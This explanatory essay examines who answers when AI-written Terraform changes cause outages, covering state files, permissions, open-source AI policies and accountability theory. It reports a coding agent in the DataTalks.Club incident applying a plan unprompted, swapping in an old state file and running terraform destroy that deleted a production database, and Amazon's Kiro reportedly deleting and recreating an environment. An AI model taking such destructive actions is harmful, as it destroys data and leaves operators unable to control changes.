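# Who answers when AI-written infrastructure code causes an outage

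## How AI-written changes reach production, and what responsibility means

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks, databases and permissions in text files, which a software tool reads to create or change those resources. The alternative is to set them up manually through a cloud provider's website. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write such files, describes the practice as a way to bring software engineering habits such as version history, change review and automated testing to infrastructure.

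Coding agents are AI systems that write code and can also run commands, open change requests or deploy. They now write many infrastructure code files, and some also carry out the changes. When such a change takes down a service in production (the live systems that customers depend on), people disagree about who should answer for it. Some say the engineer who approved or ran the change should. Others point to the employer that set the permissions and the pace of work, or to the companies that sell the AI tool and the cloud service. Still others think it is a mistake to ask humans to read every change, and want automated checks instead. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a change reaches production and what people mean by "responsible".

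### From request to production

A small change might start when a firewall blocks a company's reporting service from a database it needs to read, and an engineer asks a coding agent to let the traffic through. The engineer is the operator, the person who directs the agent or approves its change. The agent often uses the operator's permissions.

The company manages its infrastructure with Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp. Terraform is declarative, which means that the files describe the desired end state and the tool works out the steps. To open a port, the agent adds a block of perhaps ten lines that declares a rule with a port number and a range of addresses that may connect. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before anyone merges it into the main copy of the code.

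The next step is the plan, which doesn't change anything yet. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform reads the current condition of the existing resources, compares the files with its own record of those resources, and lists the actions that would make the infrastructure match the files. In the output, a plus sign marks an object that Terraform will create, a minus sign marks one it will destroy, and the two together mark one it will destroy and then recreate. The count at the bottom for the firewall rule is one to add, none to change, and none to destroy.

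The count would be the same if the agent had typed the wrong address range and opened the database to the entire internet. The error would appear only in the detailed lines, and only a reader who knows which addresses the reporting service uses would recognize it.

Then a colleague, a program, or both approve the change. The colleague reads the pull request and the plan, while the program compares the plan with written rules and blocks forbidden changes (engineers call this policy as code). In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents with the contracts that govern such tools. They say an approval shows that a party with authority performed the act of approving, but not what that party understood.

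After the merge, an automated series of steps called a pipeline runs the apply command, which carries out a plan. This plan may differ from the one the reviewer read. HashiCorp calls the plan printed for review "speculative" and warns that other changes made in the meantime can alter the final effect, so a team should check again before applying. A stricter method is to save the plan to a file and apply exactly that file.

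Terraform's apply command normally prints its plan and waits for a person to type "yes". According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the auto-approve option skips this prompt, and so does passing in a saved plan file, which Terraform treats as approval. In a pipeline that uses either method, nobody types "yes" when production changes, so any human judgement about the change came earlier.

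### The state file

Terraform records which real resources it manages in a state file. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server named "foo" in the code and "i-abcd1234" by the cloud provider; the state file links the two names. Early prototypes had no state file and relied on labels attached to the cloud resources, which failed because not every resource accepts labels.

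What Terraform plans for an object depends on where it finds the object:

| In the code? | In the state file? | What Terraform plans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create a new object |
| Yes | Yes | Change the object if it differs from the code, otherwise nothing |
| No | Yes | Destroy the object |
| No | No | Nothing, even if the object exists |

By design, Terraform destroys anything that is in the state file but no longer in the code, so an engineer can remove a server by deleting its block of text. This causes problems when the state file is wrong. If the file is missing, Terraform treats every object in the code as new and plans a second copy of everything. If someone substitutes a different state file, a destroy command acts on whatever that file lists. The command can then delete the wrong things even if it is correct and the person who allowed it understands what it does. *How I Dropped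 Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev encountered both errors in one evening in February 2026. A coding agent swapped in an older state file, and a cleanup of duplicates wiped out a live course platform.

This mistake is easy to make because Terraform by default keeps the state in a local file on whichever machine ran it. HashiCorp's *State* recommends shared remote storage partly because a team can lose the local copy. In large installations, checking every live resource before each plan is too slow, so engineers often turn that check off and treat the stored state as accurate. Terraform can then base a plan on outdated entries.

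### Why infrastructure is different from ordinary code

Unlike an edit to a web page's code, an infrastructure change can alter the company's network. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) point out in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* that such a change can open a network path, grant a permission or start costly resources once a tool such as Terraform applies it. Some changes also force Terraform to replace an object, which may delete any data the object holds.

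Undoing the damage is also harder. When a new version of an application misbehaves, the team can usually restore the old one, although application code can corrupt data too. Terraform has no undo command. Before it destroys everything it manages, it prints the warning "There is no undo," as HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* shows. HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* recommends that teams return the code to its last good version and apply it again. That works well for the firewall rule. For a deleted database, it creates a new, empty database with the right name and size, and the team can recover the contents only if a backup survived.

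If a Terraform apply fails halfway, Terraform does not undo the changes it has already made. It records those changes and stops, which may leave the infrastructure matching neither the old code nor the new. Restoring an older state file is not a simple fix, because a state file that does not match the code can cause further unintended changes.

Testing offers less protection for infrastructure code than for ordinary code. An agent that writes ordinary code can run it, watch it fail, and try again. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent cannot safely do this with infrastructure code on live systems, and that the plan is only a partial substitute because it covers the resources that the tool manages and cannot fully check a change that involves anything created outside the tool. A team can test changes in a separate environment, which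 helps to the extent that it resembles the real one.

### What the AI does, and with whose permissions

AI takes part in this process in three ways. It can advise, as when an engineer asks how to write a firewall rule, then writes and deploys the rule themselves. It can write the code, which a person then deploys. It can also run the apply command itself, deploying the code with the operator's permissions.

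HashiCorp offers a server that connects AI models to Terraform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference* lists functions that look up documentation, functions that create a plan without applying it, and functions that apply changes or destroy infrastructure. The functions that apply or destroy stay off until someone sets a variable that enables destructive operations. If an agent applies changes through this server and an outage follows, the decision to enable those functions should be part of any discussion of who is responsible.

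The switch only restrains agents that go through the server. An agent with command-line access can often call the cloud provider directly. What it can do there depends on its permissions, the rules that state which identity may perform which action on which resource. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, described the usual arrangement in an April 2026 security post. A coding assistant takes its credentials from the developer's machine, and without further controls those are often administrator credentials or even production roles. Companies granted such broad permissions assuming that a human would think before deleting something. An agent inherits the permissions without that safeguard and can make thousands of calls in seconds. AWS therefore advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it holds, and to set permissions according to how much damage they would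 accept. Engineers call the extent of that possible damage the blast radius.

When an agent uses a developer's permissions, the logs can also be harder to interpret. In March 2026 AWS described markers that it attaches to requests coming through the MCP servers it runs. Customers can use these markers to let agents read stored files but not delete them, and to identify agents' actions in the logs. A request that an agent sends from the developer's command line carries the developer's credentials and no such marker, so an investigator may have trouble telling which of them sent it.

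The line between writing and deploying code is not always clear. An engineer who lets an agent run every command, but presses a key to confirm each one, has formally approved the deployment. Much of the dispute is about how much responsibility that approval should carry.

### Five questions in one

Suppose the agent's edit replaced an existing firewall rule instead of adding a new one, and the company's checkout page couldn't connect to its database for an hour. "Who is responsible?" could mean any of five things.

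Responsibility could mean having caused the outage. The agent wrote the edit, a colleague approved it, and the pipeline applied it. The checkout page would have stayed up without any one of these steps, so all three were causes. Being a cause does not determine responsibility in any other sense.

Responsibility for an outage could mean having had the task of preventing it. Who had that task depends on how the company divided the work. Perhaps the reviewer was supposed to catch such errors, or the team that maintains the automated checks was. Nobody may have had the task.

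Explaining the outage is a separate responsibility, and it often falls to someone who never touched the change, such as a head of infrastructure who has to face the company's management or its largest customer.

Blame depends on what a person knew, could have noticed and had time to do. A reviewer who saw the line showing the replacement and approved the change anyway is more to blame than one who missed it because the schedule required approving forty changes that day.

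Liability is the legal duty to bear or compensate a loss, and contracts and courts determine who has it. The company may owe its customers refunds even if no employee did anything blameworthy. Farrag and Saber report that AI toolmakers' terms generally make the user, in this case the company, responsible for the output.

Keeping the questions separate resolves some disagreements. Two engineers who disagree about whether the reviewer is responsible can both be right if one means that catching the error was the reviewer's job and the other means that the reviewer doesn't deserve blame. Scholars of public administration make some of the same distinctions. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a formulation by Olsen that treats establishing the facts, assigning causes and responsibility, judging conduct and imposing sanctions as separate tasks.

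### Accountability, and why an AI tool cannot have it today

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever is in a position to judge, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also applies here.

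Scholars have disputed whether that last element belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it, arguing that the possibility of sanctions, even if they are never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences need not be formal, and can include bad publicity or a reward. Openness alone is not enough, because even if a company publishes every plan and log, no one is accountable for them until somebody has to answer a forum's questions.

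An AI tool can meet only part of what accountability requires. An agent asked why it replaced the firewall rule will usually produce an explanation and answer any further questions, but it owes no forum that explanation and has no job, money or reputation of its own to lose. A company can revoke the agent's permissions, and the maker can retrain the model. These measures change what happens next, and Bovens even counts a forum's power to block a decision among the possible consequences. But they don't hold the agent to account, any more than switching off a faulty pump holds the pump to account. The losses fall on the operator who loses a tool or the maker who loses a customer, and those are the parties who can owe an explanation.

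An agent can therefore be among the causes of an outage, and a company can even assign it to check changes. Farrag and Saber found that one vendor, Cursor, documents a product that approves pull requests below a risk threshold set by a human. The duty to explain an outage, the blame for it and its financial cost still fall on people and organisations, though there may not always be someone who bears them. Farrag and Saber cite Matthias's worry that an operator who cannot fully predict a system may not meet the conditions for responsibility, and that the machine cannot bear responsibility either, which could leave no one responsible.

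### How common these changes are

Barrak and colleagues collected 349,156 infrastructure pull requests opened in 49,241 public GitHub repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. They found evidence of AI agents in 11 percent of them. In 10,779 requests the agent's role was disclosed, because an agent's account had opened the request or its description carried an agent's signature. Another 27,842 came from a developer's account, or occasionally a bot's, and only traces in the individual commits, such as a line reading "Generated with Claude Code", showed that an agent was involved. Conventional bots, which mostly update version numbers, accounted for a further 32 percent of the total.

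The average does not show how much agent contributions have grown. Before May 2025, agents contributed to fewer than 100 of these requests a month. In May 2026, they contributed to 8,057 of about 35,400, or nearly 23 percent.

A pull request in a public repository may not affect a live system, and the count excludes companies' private repositories, where practice may differ. It also misses cases where a developer used an agent and no trace remained, so Barrak and colleagues treat their count of undisclosed agent work as a lower bound. Even so, they found 2.6 undisclosed requests for every disclosed one. So for most of the agent-assisted changes the study detected, a reviewer who looked only at the name on the request would not have known that an agent was involved.

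## The view that the person who deploys a change answers for it

Some engineers hold that whoever deploys a change to production answers for what it does, whether a person or an AI wrote it. An engineer who deploys an agent's firewall rule is as responsible for it as if they had typed it themselves. In *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?*, Agunbiade (2026), an engineer at the infrastructure company Gruntwork, writes that AI has made engineers far more productive but that "nothing has changed about accountability", and that the engineer is "still on the hook" when production goes down.

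### The argument

The strongest case for this view runs as follows:

1. When a change causes an outage, someone must be able to explain it to a forum and bear the consequences.
2. An AI tool cannot do this, because it owes nobody an explanation and has nothing to lose.
3. The operator had the authority to stop the change.
4. Authority without understanding makes an approval empty, because a person who cannot recognize a bad change will approve it as readily as a good one.
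5. So whoever deploys a change must understand the system well enough to catch a mistake, and answers for the result if they deploy without that understanding.

The first two premises rule out only the tool, since the employer and the company that made the tool can also explain themselves and pay. The third premise singles out the operator as the last person who could have said no. That is a good reason to include the operator but not to excuse everyone else, since the employer could also have stopped the change by withholding the permissions. The argument therefore shows at most that the operator answers for a share of the outage.

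In the fourth premise, supporters of this view make understanding a change a duty that comes before deploying it. An operator who doesn't understand a change can decline to deploy it, and deploying it anyway is already a fault. Without this duty, an operator who reads nothing might seem less to blame than one who reads carefully and misses a detail, because blame depends partly on what a person knew, and an engineer worried about blame would do best to look at as little as possible.

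A duty like this is fair only if people can meet it. An employee on a tight schedule may not be free to decline a change, and how often reviewers catch errors, even when they have time, has to be measured. The argument is strongest for an operator who has the time and information to review a change and is free to refuse it.

### From an IBM training page to open-source rules

The first two premises are much older than coding agents. A page from a 1979 internal IBM training course says "A computer can never be held accountable", and concludes that a computer must therefore "never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, tried to trace the page. Someone had found it among their father's work documents and apparently first shared a picture of it on Twitter in February 2017. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archives could not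 find another copy. Branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, so the page is weak evidence of what IBM as a company thought. Willison found nobody who could say more about its origin.

Under this wording, a manager who signs whatever the computer prints has formally made the decision. The wording doesn't require people to understand what they sign, but several open-source projects have now written that requirement into their rules.

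The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a good example. Each proposed change, called a patch, carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which a named person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. The current version of the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add that line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign it and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

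A companion document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, says contributors must understand what they send and "be able to defend everything" in it. If they can't, they should not send it, and if they do, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review. This is close to Bovens's definition of accountability because the maintainer is the forum, the submitter has to answer the maintainer's questions, and rejection is the sanction.

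It also addresses a worry that kernel developers had raised. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that the developer David Hildenbrand feared having to deal with contributors who could not explain their own code and simply passed his questions to the tool that had written it. Such contributors have accepted responsibility in name, but they cannot answer a maintainer's questions themselves.

Other projects have similar rules. LLVM, which develops tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to look at it, and to be able to answer questions about it. Under its policy, the contributor is "always the author" and "fully accountable". The *Tool-Generated Content Policy* of KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards, has almost the same wording. At Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers, Cosgrove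 told contributors in *Updates to the AI usage policy* that the author of a pull request is "responsible for understanding every change". QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, instead essentially bans AI-generated contributions, according to LWN.

The projects differ on whether contributors have to disclose the use of AI. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) asks for a sentence about it in the pull request description, so that reviewers can apply appropriate scrutiny. The Linux kernel used an "Assisted-by" tag, which at first named the tool and the model version. By September 2026 its documentation had replaced these details with the letters "LLM". Maintainers meeting in Prague on 8 October decided to drop the tag, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), and the kernel's rules no longer mention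 it.

One reason was that too few people used the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits for the then forthcoming Linux 7.3 carried it, and that developers believed AI was used much more widely. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement and others ignored it.

Slashdot's headline goes further than the kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content, which still ask contributors to say which tools they used and for which parts. Pinchart (2026), in *Documentation*, pointed this out in July, when another developer first proposed removing the tag.

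Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, considers the tool irrelevant. Linuxiac quotes his sarcastic suggestion that the project also forbid compilers, so that developers have to write assembly code to prove they understand their programs. If the submitter answers for everything, a model's help does not change their responsibility. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that without the tag nobody can readily tell whether AI-generated code introduced a given defect. That makes it harder to learn which tools cause failures, but it does not change who answers for the patch.

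Another objection is that the human name on a change can become a formality. GitHub lets a user assign a task to Copilot, an agent that opens a pull request from its own account. In the Kubernetes discussion *Updates to the AI usage policy*, brendan (2026) asked why the project should not accept these pull requests directly, since re-creating one under his own name was "just busy work". He is right if he only copies the request, because his name adds something only if he has read the change.

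These policies show that experienced developers hold the view, but they are poor evidence that it prevents outages. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* gives a different reason for its rule, a rise during 2025 in nuisance contributions that were wasting reviewers' time. In these projects, someone else also reads the code after the submitter does.

In October 2026 Torvalds submitted ten patches, written with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to speed up cases where many processors read the same file. Under his direction, the agent wrote and reviewed the code and wrote the tests, and he ran the benchmarks. Slashdot relays a report that other reviewers then found a race condition, an error that appears only when two operations happen in the wrong order. Kernel developers make such errors without AI too. But Torvalds presumably understands the kernel as well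 as anyone, and other people still had to find this one, whereas an engineer who deploys an infrastructure change alone has no other reviewers.

### One evening at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev was working alone when he lost a production database on 26 February 2026. He runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev described the evening in his newsletter, alexeyondata, and later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

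The trouble began when Grigorev, who wanted to move a new project's website to AWS, added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform so that the two could share a private network. Claude Code advised him to keep them apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. He knew more than enough to recognize the risk that commands meant for the small new website could now reach the course database, and he decided the saving was worth it.

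At about ten in the evening, Grigorev started deploying from a new computer. The Terraform state file was still on the old one, though he thought it was in S3, AWS's storage service. Knowing where the file was would have stopped him. He couldn't have known this from general skill with Terraform, but he could have checked by looking in his configuration for a remote storage location.

He then let the agent run Terraform's plan and apply steps. The plan listed about a hundred resources to create, where he expected five or six. He saw that this made no sense, but the agent was already applying the plan because he was running it in a mode that skips requests for permission. He stopped it, asked why there were so many, and learned that Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. He knew enough to reject the plan, but the agent didn't pause to let him do so before applying it.

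The interrupted apply had left duplicate resources behind. Grigorev told the agent to delete only those, to leave production alone, and to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates through the AWS command-line tool and was deleting them. To check this, Grigorev would have needed to know which resources in his AWS account were a few minutes old and which were serving students. Nothing in his two accounts of the incident suggests that this stage damaged production.

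Meanwhile Grigorev went to the old computer, packed the Terraform folder and its state file into an archive, and copied it across. He pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the current one. From then on, the resources Terraform managed were those of the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. Unpacking an archive is not a Terraform command, so it produced no plan that could have warned him. To notice the replacement, he would have had to watch what the agent did with the files or check afterwards which state file was in use.

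Deleting the duplicates one at a time was going badly, and the agent proposed terraform destroy instead, on the grounds that Terraform had created these resources and removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The reasoning was sound for the state file he thought was there, but to stop the command he had to know that the file now listed the course platform's network, database and load balancers. A list of what Terraform was about to destroy would have included them. According to the timeline in his newsletter, however, the command ran with auto-approve, so Terraform did not wait for anyone to review such a list.

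By about eleven the platform was down. Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night at two. Then he found that the backups had disappeared too. He told Rootly he had not known that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups. Agunbiade explains more precisely that the delete request allowed AWS to remove the automated backups. If Grigorev had known this in advance, he would have had a reason to keep a copy elsewhere. The platform would still have gone down that night, but with a copy he could have started restoring the data at once.

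Instead, Grigorev depended on AWS. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his cloud costs, and AWS replied in about 40 minutes. It had a snapshot that did not appear in his console. While its engineers worked on that, he rebuilt the servers and the network fairly quickly from the Terraform code. AWS restored the snapshot exactly 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table. Without the snapshot, Grigorev expected to lose the records of the older courses permanently.

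### His verdict and his new rules

Grigorev wrote in alexeyondata, "This incident was my fault." He had treated plan, apply and destroy as things he could delegate, which removed what he called "the last safety layer". He had also trusted backups he had never fully tested and left the database too easy to delete. In the interview he said he did not blame Claude, because he had seen the destroy command and had not stopped it. But he also said the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production at all.

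He no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands, and he now reviews every plan and runs every destructive action himself.

Grigorev's other changes do not depend on his attention. He moved the state file to S3 and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated job builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to confirm that it works. Someone could still turn off the deletion protection with a deliberate command, but these measures would have helped when he was wrong about which state file he was using. He also gave the new project its own Terraform setup, but kept both projects in one AWS account to save himself work.

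### Did understanding fail him?

Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he told Rootly that he knew this project well enough to make a change if someone woke him in the night. He still missed the mistake. Understanding a change involves knowing the code, the plan and the running system, and that evening he had some of this knowledge but not all of it. His case therefore doesn't show that understanding offers little protection.

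Understanding the code means knowing what the files describe. Neither of Grigorev's accounts mentions an error in the code that the agent wrote. A reviewer could have read every line and reasonably approved it, unless they happened to ask where the state file was.

Understanding the plan means knowing what Terraform is about to do and whether anyone wants that. Grigorev understood the plan when he saw a hundred resources instead of six, but he did not read a plan for the destroy command.

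Understanding the running system means knowing what is live now: which resources hold data that nobody can recreate, where the backups are, and which state file Terraform will use. Grigorev was wrong about this several times. This knowledge also goes out of date more easily than knowledge of Terraform. His skill with Terraform didn't change between ten and eleven o'clock, but his picture of the working folder was wrong from the moment the agent unpacked the archive.

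Delegation probably made this worse. Grigorev said that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state into that folder and then run destroy, because he knows exactly what that does. Nobody can test this claim, but it is plausible, because people who carry out each step themselves learn the current state of the infrastructure as they work, while someone supervising an agent has to check it separately.

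The case supports the premise that authority is useless without understanding. Grigorev could have stopped the destroy command, but he let it run because he was mistaken about what it would delete. The argument concludes that a deployer must understand the system, and expertise alone is not enough to meet that requirement. The deployer also has to check the current facts before each command that could destroy something, which is roughly what Grigorev's new rules require.

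A defender of the view can fairly reply that Grigorev would have passed such a check. The course database would have been on the list, and he had already shown he could spot a plan that made no sense. He skipped a check he was able to make, and he had chosen the settings that let him skip it. This seems right as an account of blame, and Grigorev evidently agrees.

This view is less convincing as a way to prevent the next outage. A skilled engineer skipped the check late in the evening, when the agent offered a sensible reason for going ahead, and other engineers will do the same. Agunbiade argues that a system is fragile if its safety depends on "individual discipline". His company sells a workflow with enforced checks, but the details of the case support him. Deletion protection would have prevented the loss of the database whatever Grigorev believed about the state file. Someone who understands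 the system has to set up that protection, but they can do it days ahead, without an agent waiting for an answer.

Those who want to keep the duty on the deployer could make it easier to meet. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small contributions that they can fully understand. The equivalent for infrastructure would be for operators to deploy only plans in which they can account for every resource, and to stop whenever the number of resources is unexpected. That rule would have stopped the plan with a hundred resources, provided the agent had to wait for the operator. It would also slow teams down somewhat, and speed is a reason they adopt agents.

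Grigorev could take all the blame partly because he worked alone. He decided to share the network, gave the agent its permissions, turned off its requests for confirmation, left the backups untested and let the destroy command run. In a company, several people make those decisions, and the engineer who deploys the change may have had no say in most of them. That engineer had the authority to stop the change, but so did the people who set the permissions. The employer may still call the outage "user error", as Amazon did after one described in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026).

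## The view that the organisation answers

On this view, an engineer who approves an agent's change makes only the last of many decisions that lead to an outage. Before the pull request arrived, managers had chosen what the agent's credentials could delete, how fast the team had to work, how much it should use AI, and how many people were available to review the results. They had also decided whether one wrong change could take down one service or all of them. When an agent's edit cuts the checkout page off from its database, the approving engineer could have stopped that edit, but management could have limited the harm from any such edit.

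Supporters of this view can accept that the engineer made a mistake. They hold that the organisation owes an explanation and a remedy, and that the engineer deserves less blame if the employer took away the time or information needed to do better.

### The argument from working conditions

An employer largely decides how much time an engineer has for each change. An engineer who has to approve forty changes in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each, if they do nothing else. If the employer lays off half the reviewers and the number of changes stays the same, each remaining engineer has six minutes per change and will read less carefully, even though nobody has told them to.

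The employer decides what happens to engineers who refuse changes they don't understand. If an engineer who turns down half the queue misses a deadline and gets a poor review, the employer can't treat each approval as an entirely free choice. This weakens the argument that the deployer should answer because they were free to refuse.

Much of the public evidence about these pressures concerns Amazon, which employs the engineers, makes the coding agent Kiro and runs the cloud service AWS. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes an internal memo that steered engineers towards Kiro over other companies' tools. Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* cites a Financial Times report that the company wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Amazon has since added OpenAI's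 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to the choice of tools, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

A weekly target is not very demanding, since an engineer could meet it by asking one question. Some employees still describe stronger pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon told staff their AI usage would not count in performance reviews, but that several worried managers were watching it anyway. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by how much they used AI, and neither company was measuring whether anyone had read the output.

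Amazon also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. She also cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by the company ActivTrak, which found that time spent on focused, uninterrupted work fell 9 percent after people adopted AI tools. Reviewing a plan takes that kind of time, although the analysis covered office work in general.

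The effects on review are harder to establish. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the analyst James Andersen says some of his clients, not AWS specifically, complain of "lazy engineering". He attributes this to developers being under pressure to deliver faster and giving the AI too much latitude. Engineers may see the behaviour their managers call lazy as a workload problem.

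The argument is plausible in general but unproven for Amazon's outages, because the published accounts don't include how many changes the engineers involved were handling or whether anyone was rushing them.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Working conditions can deprive an engineer of control over an approval. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that some machines also take away control, no matter how well the employer behaves. He starts from the principle that nobody is responsible for what they could not control. To be responsible, a person must know the particular facts surrounding an action, be able to decide freely, and have alternatives to choose from.

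With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It specifies what the machine will do, so the operator can predict the result and is responsible for it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

Machines that learn while they operate don't fit this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that nobody could have predicted this, because the system has changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also cannot remove such errors, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which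 nobody has enough control over some of the machines' actions to be responsible for them.

An engineer approving an agent's change is in a better position than the elevator's manufacturer, partly because a coding agent does not usually retrain its model as it works. More importantly, the engineer doesn't need to predict what the agent will write, because the plan lists the proposed actions in advance. An engineer who has the time and knowledge to check that plan, and is free to reject it, meets all of Matthias's conditions.

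The gap opens when one of those conditions fails. Matthias says that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. An agent running commands with an engineer's credentials can have both advantages. He also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and remarks that nobody would need the program if an expert could check every result. Coding agents differ somewhat, because reading a change can be much quicker than writing it. But the more carefully an engineer checks, the less time the agent saves, so an employer that counts on the savings has a reason to want less checking.

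Even where the gap is real, it is narrower than it seems. Matthias allows that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling such a system without proper warnings, although not for the half-hour wait. An employer is in a similar position. Perhaps nobody at the company could have predicted that the agent would replace a firewall rule, but the managers who let it change production knew that agents sometimes do unexpected things. They were free to decide, and they had alternatives, such as giving the agent read-only access. By Matthias's own conditions, they can be responsible for letting the agent change production, even if nobody is responsible for the edit.

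### Elish's moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody could justly answer for a machine's actions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied cases in which the wrong person answers. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

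Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly without the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

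The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to notice. The pilots' two sticks were not linked, so neither could feel that the other was doing the opposite. When the nose was very high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

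French investigators listed several causes, including the sensors, how the aircraft's systems gave feedback, and the pilots' training and responses. American headlines focused on the pilots. One report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish doesn't fully excuse the pilots, who she says should have had the knowledge and the time to recover. But she objects that automation had taken over much of the control while the rules still left responsibility with the pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. The certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does that and the plane crashes anyway, the pilot is the only part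 of the system that can have failed.

An approval prompt can put an engineer in the same position. If the agent asks for permission and the engineer agrees, the tool has worked as designed. Any outage is then the engineer's error, even if the prompt was one of hundreds that day and didn't show what the command would delete.

However, a blamed engineer is a crumple zone only if they had little control, which someone has to establish case by case. Alexey Grigorev, who lost his course database, had chosen the agent's permissions and turned off its prompts himself. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a machine that gave patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and blame went to the manufacturer. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software before the press covered the story. Elish expects crumple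 zones mainly right after a publicised accident, before anyone has traced the fault.

### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Two disputes at Amazon show how much the answer can depend on who describes the events. The earlier one concerns AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS.

GeekWire and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* both summarise a February 2026 Financial Times account based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, these people said, engineers let Kiro make changes to an AWS system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

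Amazon employees also told the newspaper about another recent disruption involving an older assistant called Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said that in both cases engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role, which is a set of permissions an engineer can take on, had been set up wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the event affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called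 it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

The two accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted an environment. Amazon called the event brief but didn't say how long it lasted. The agent could have chosen to delete the environment but been able to do so only because a role was badly configured.

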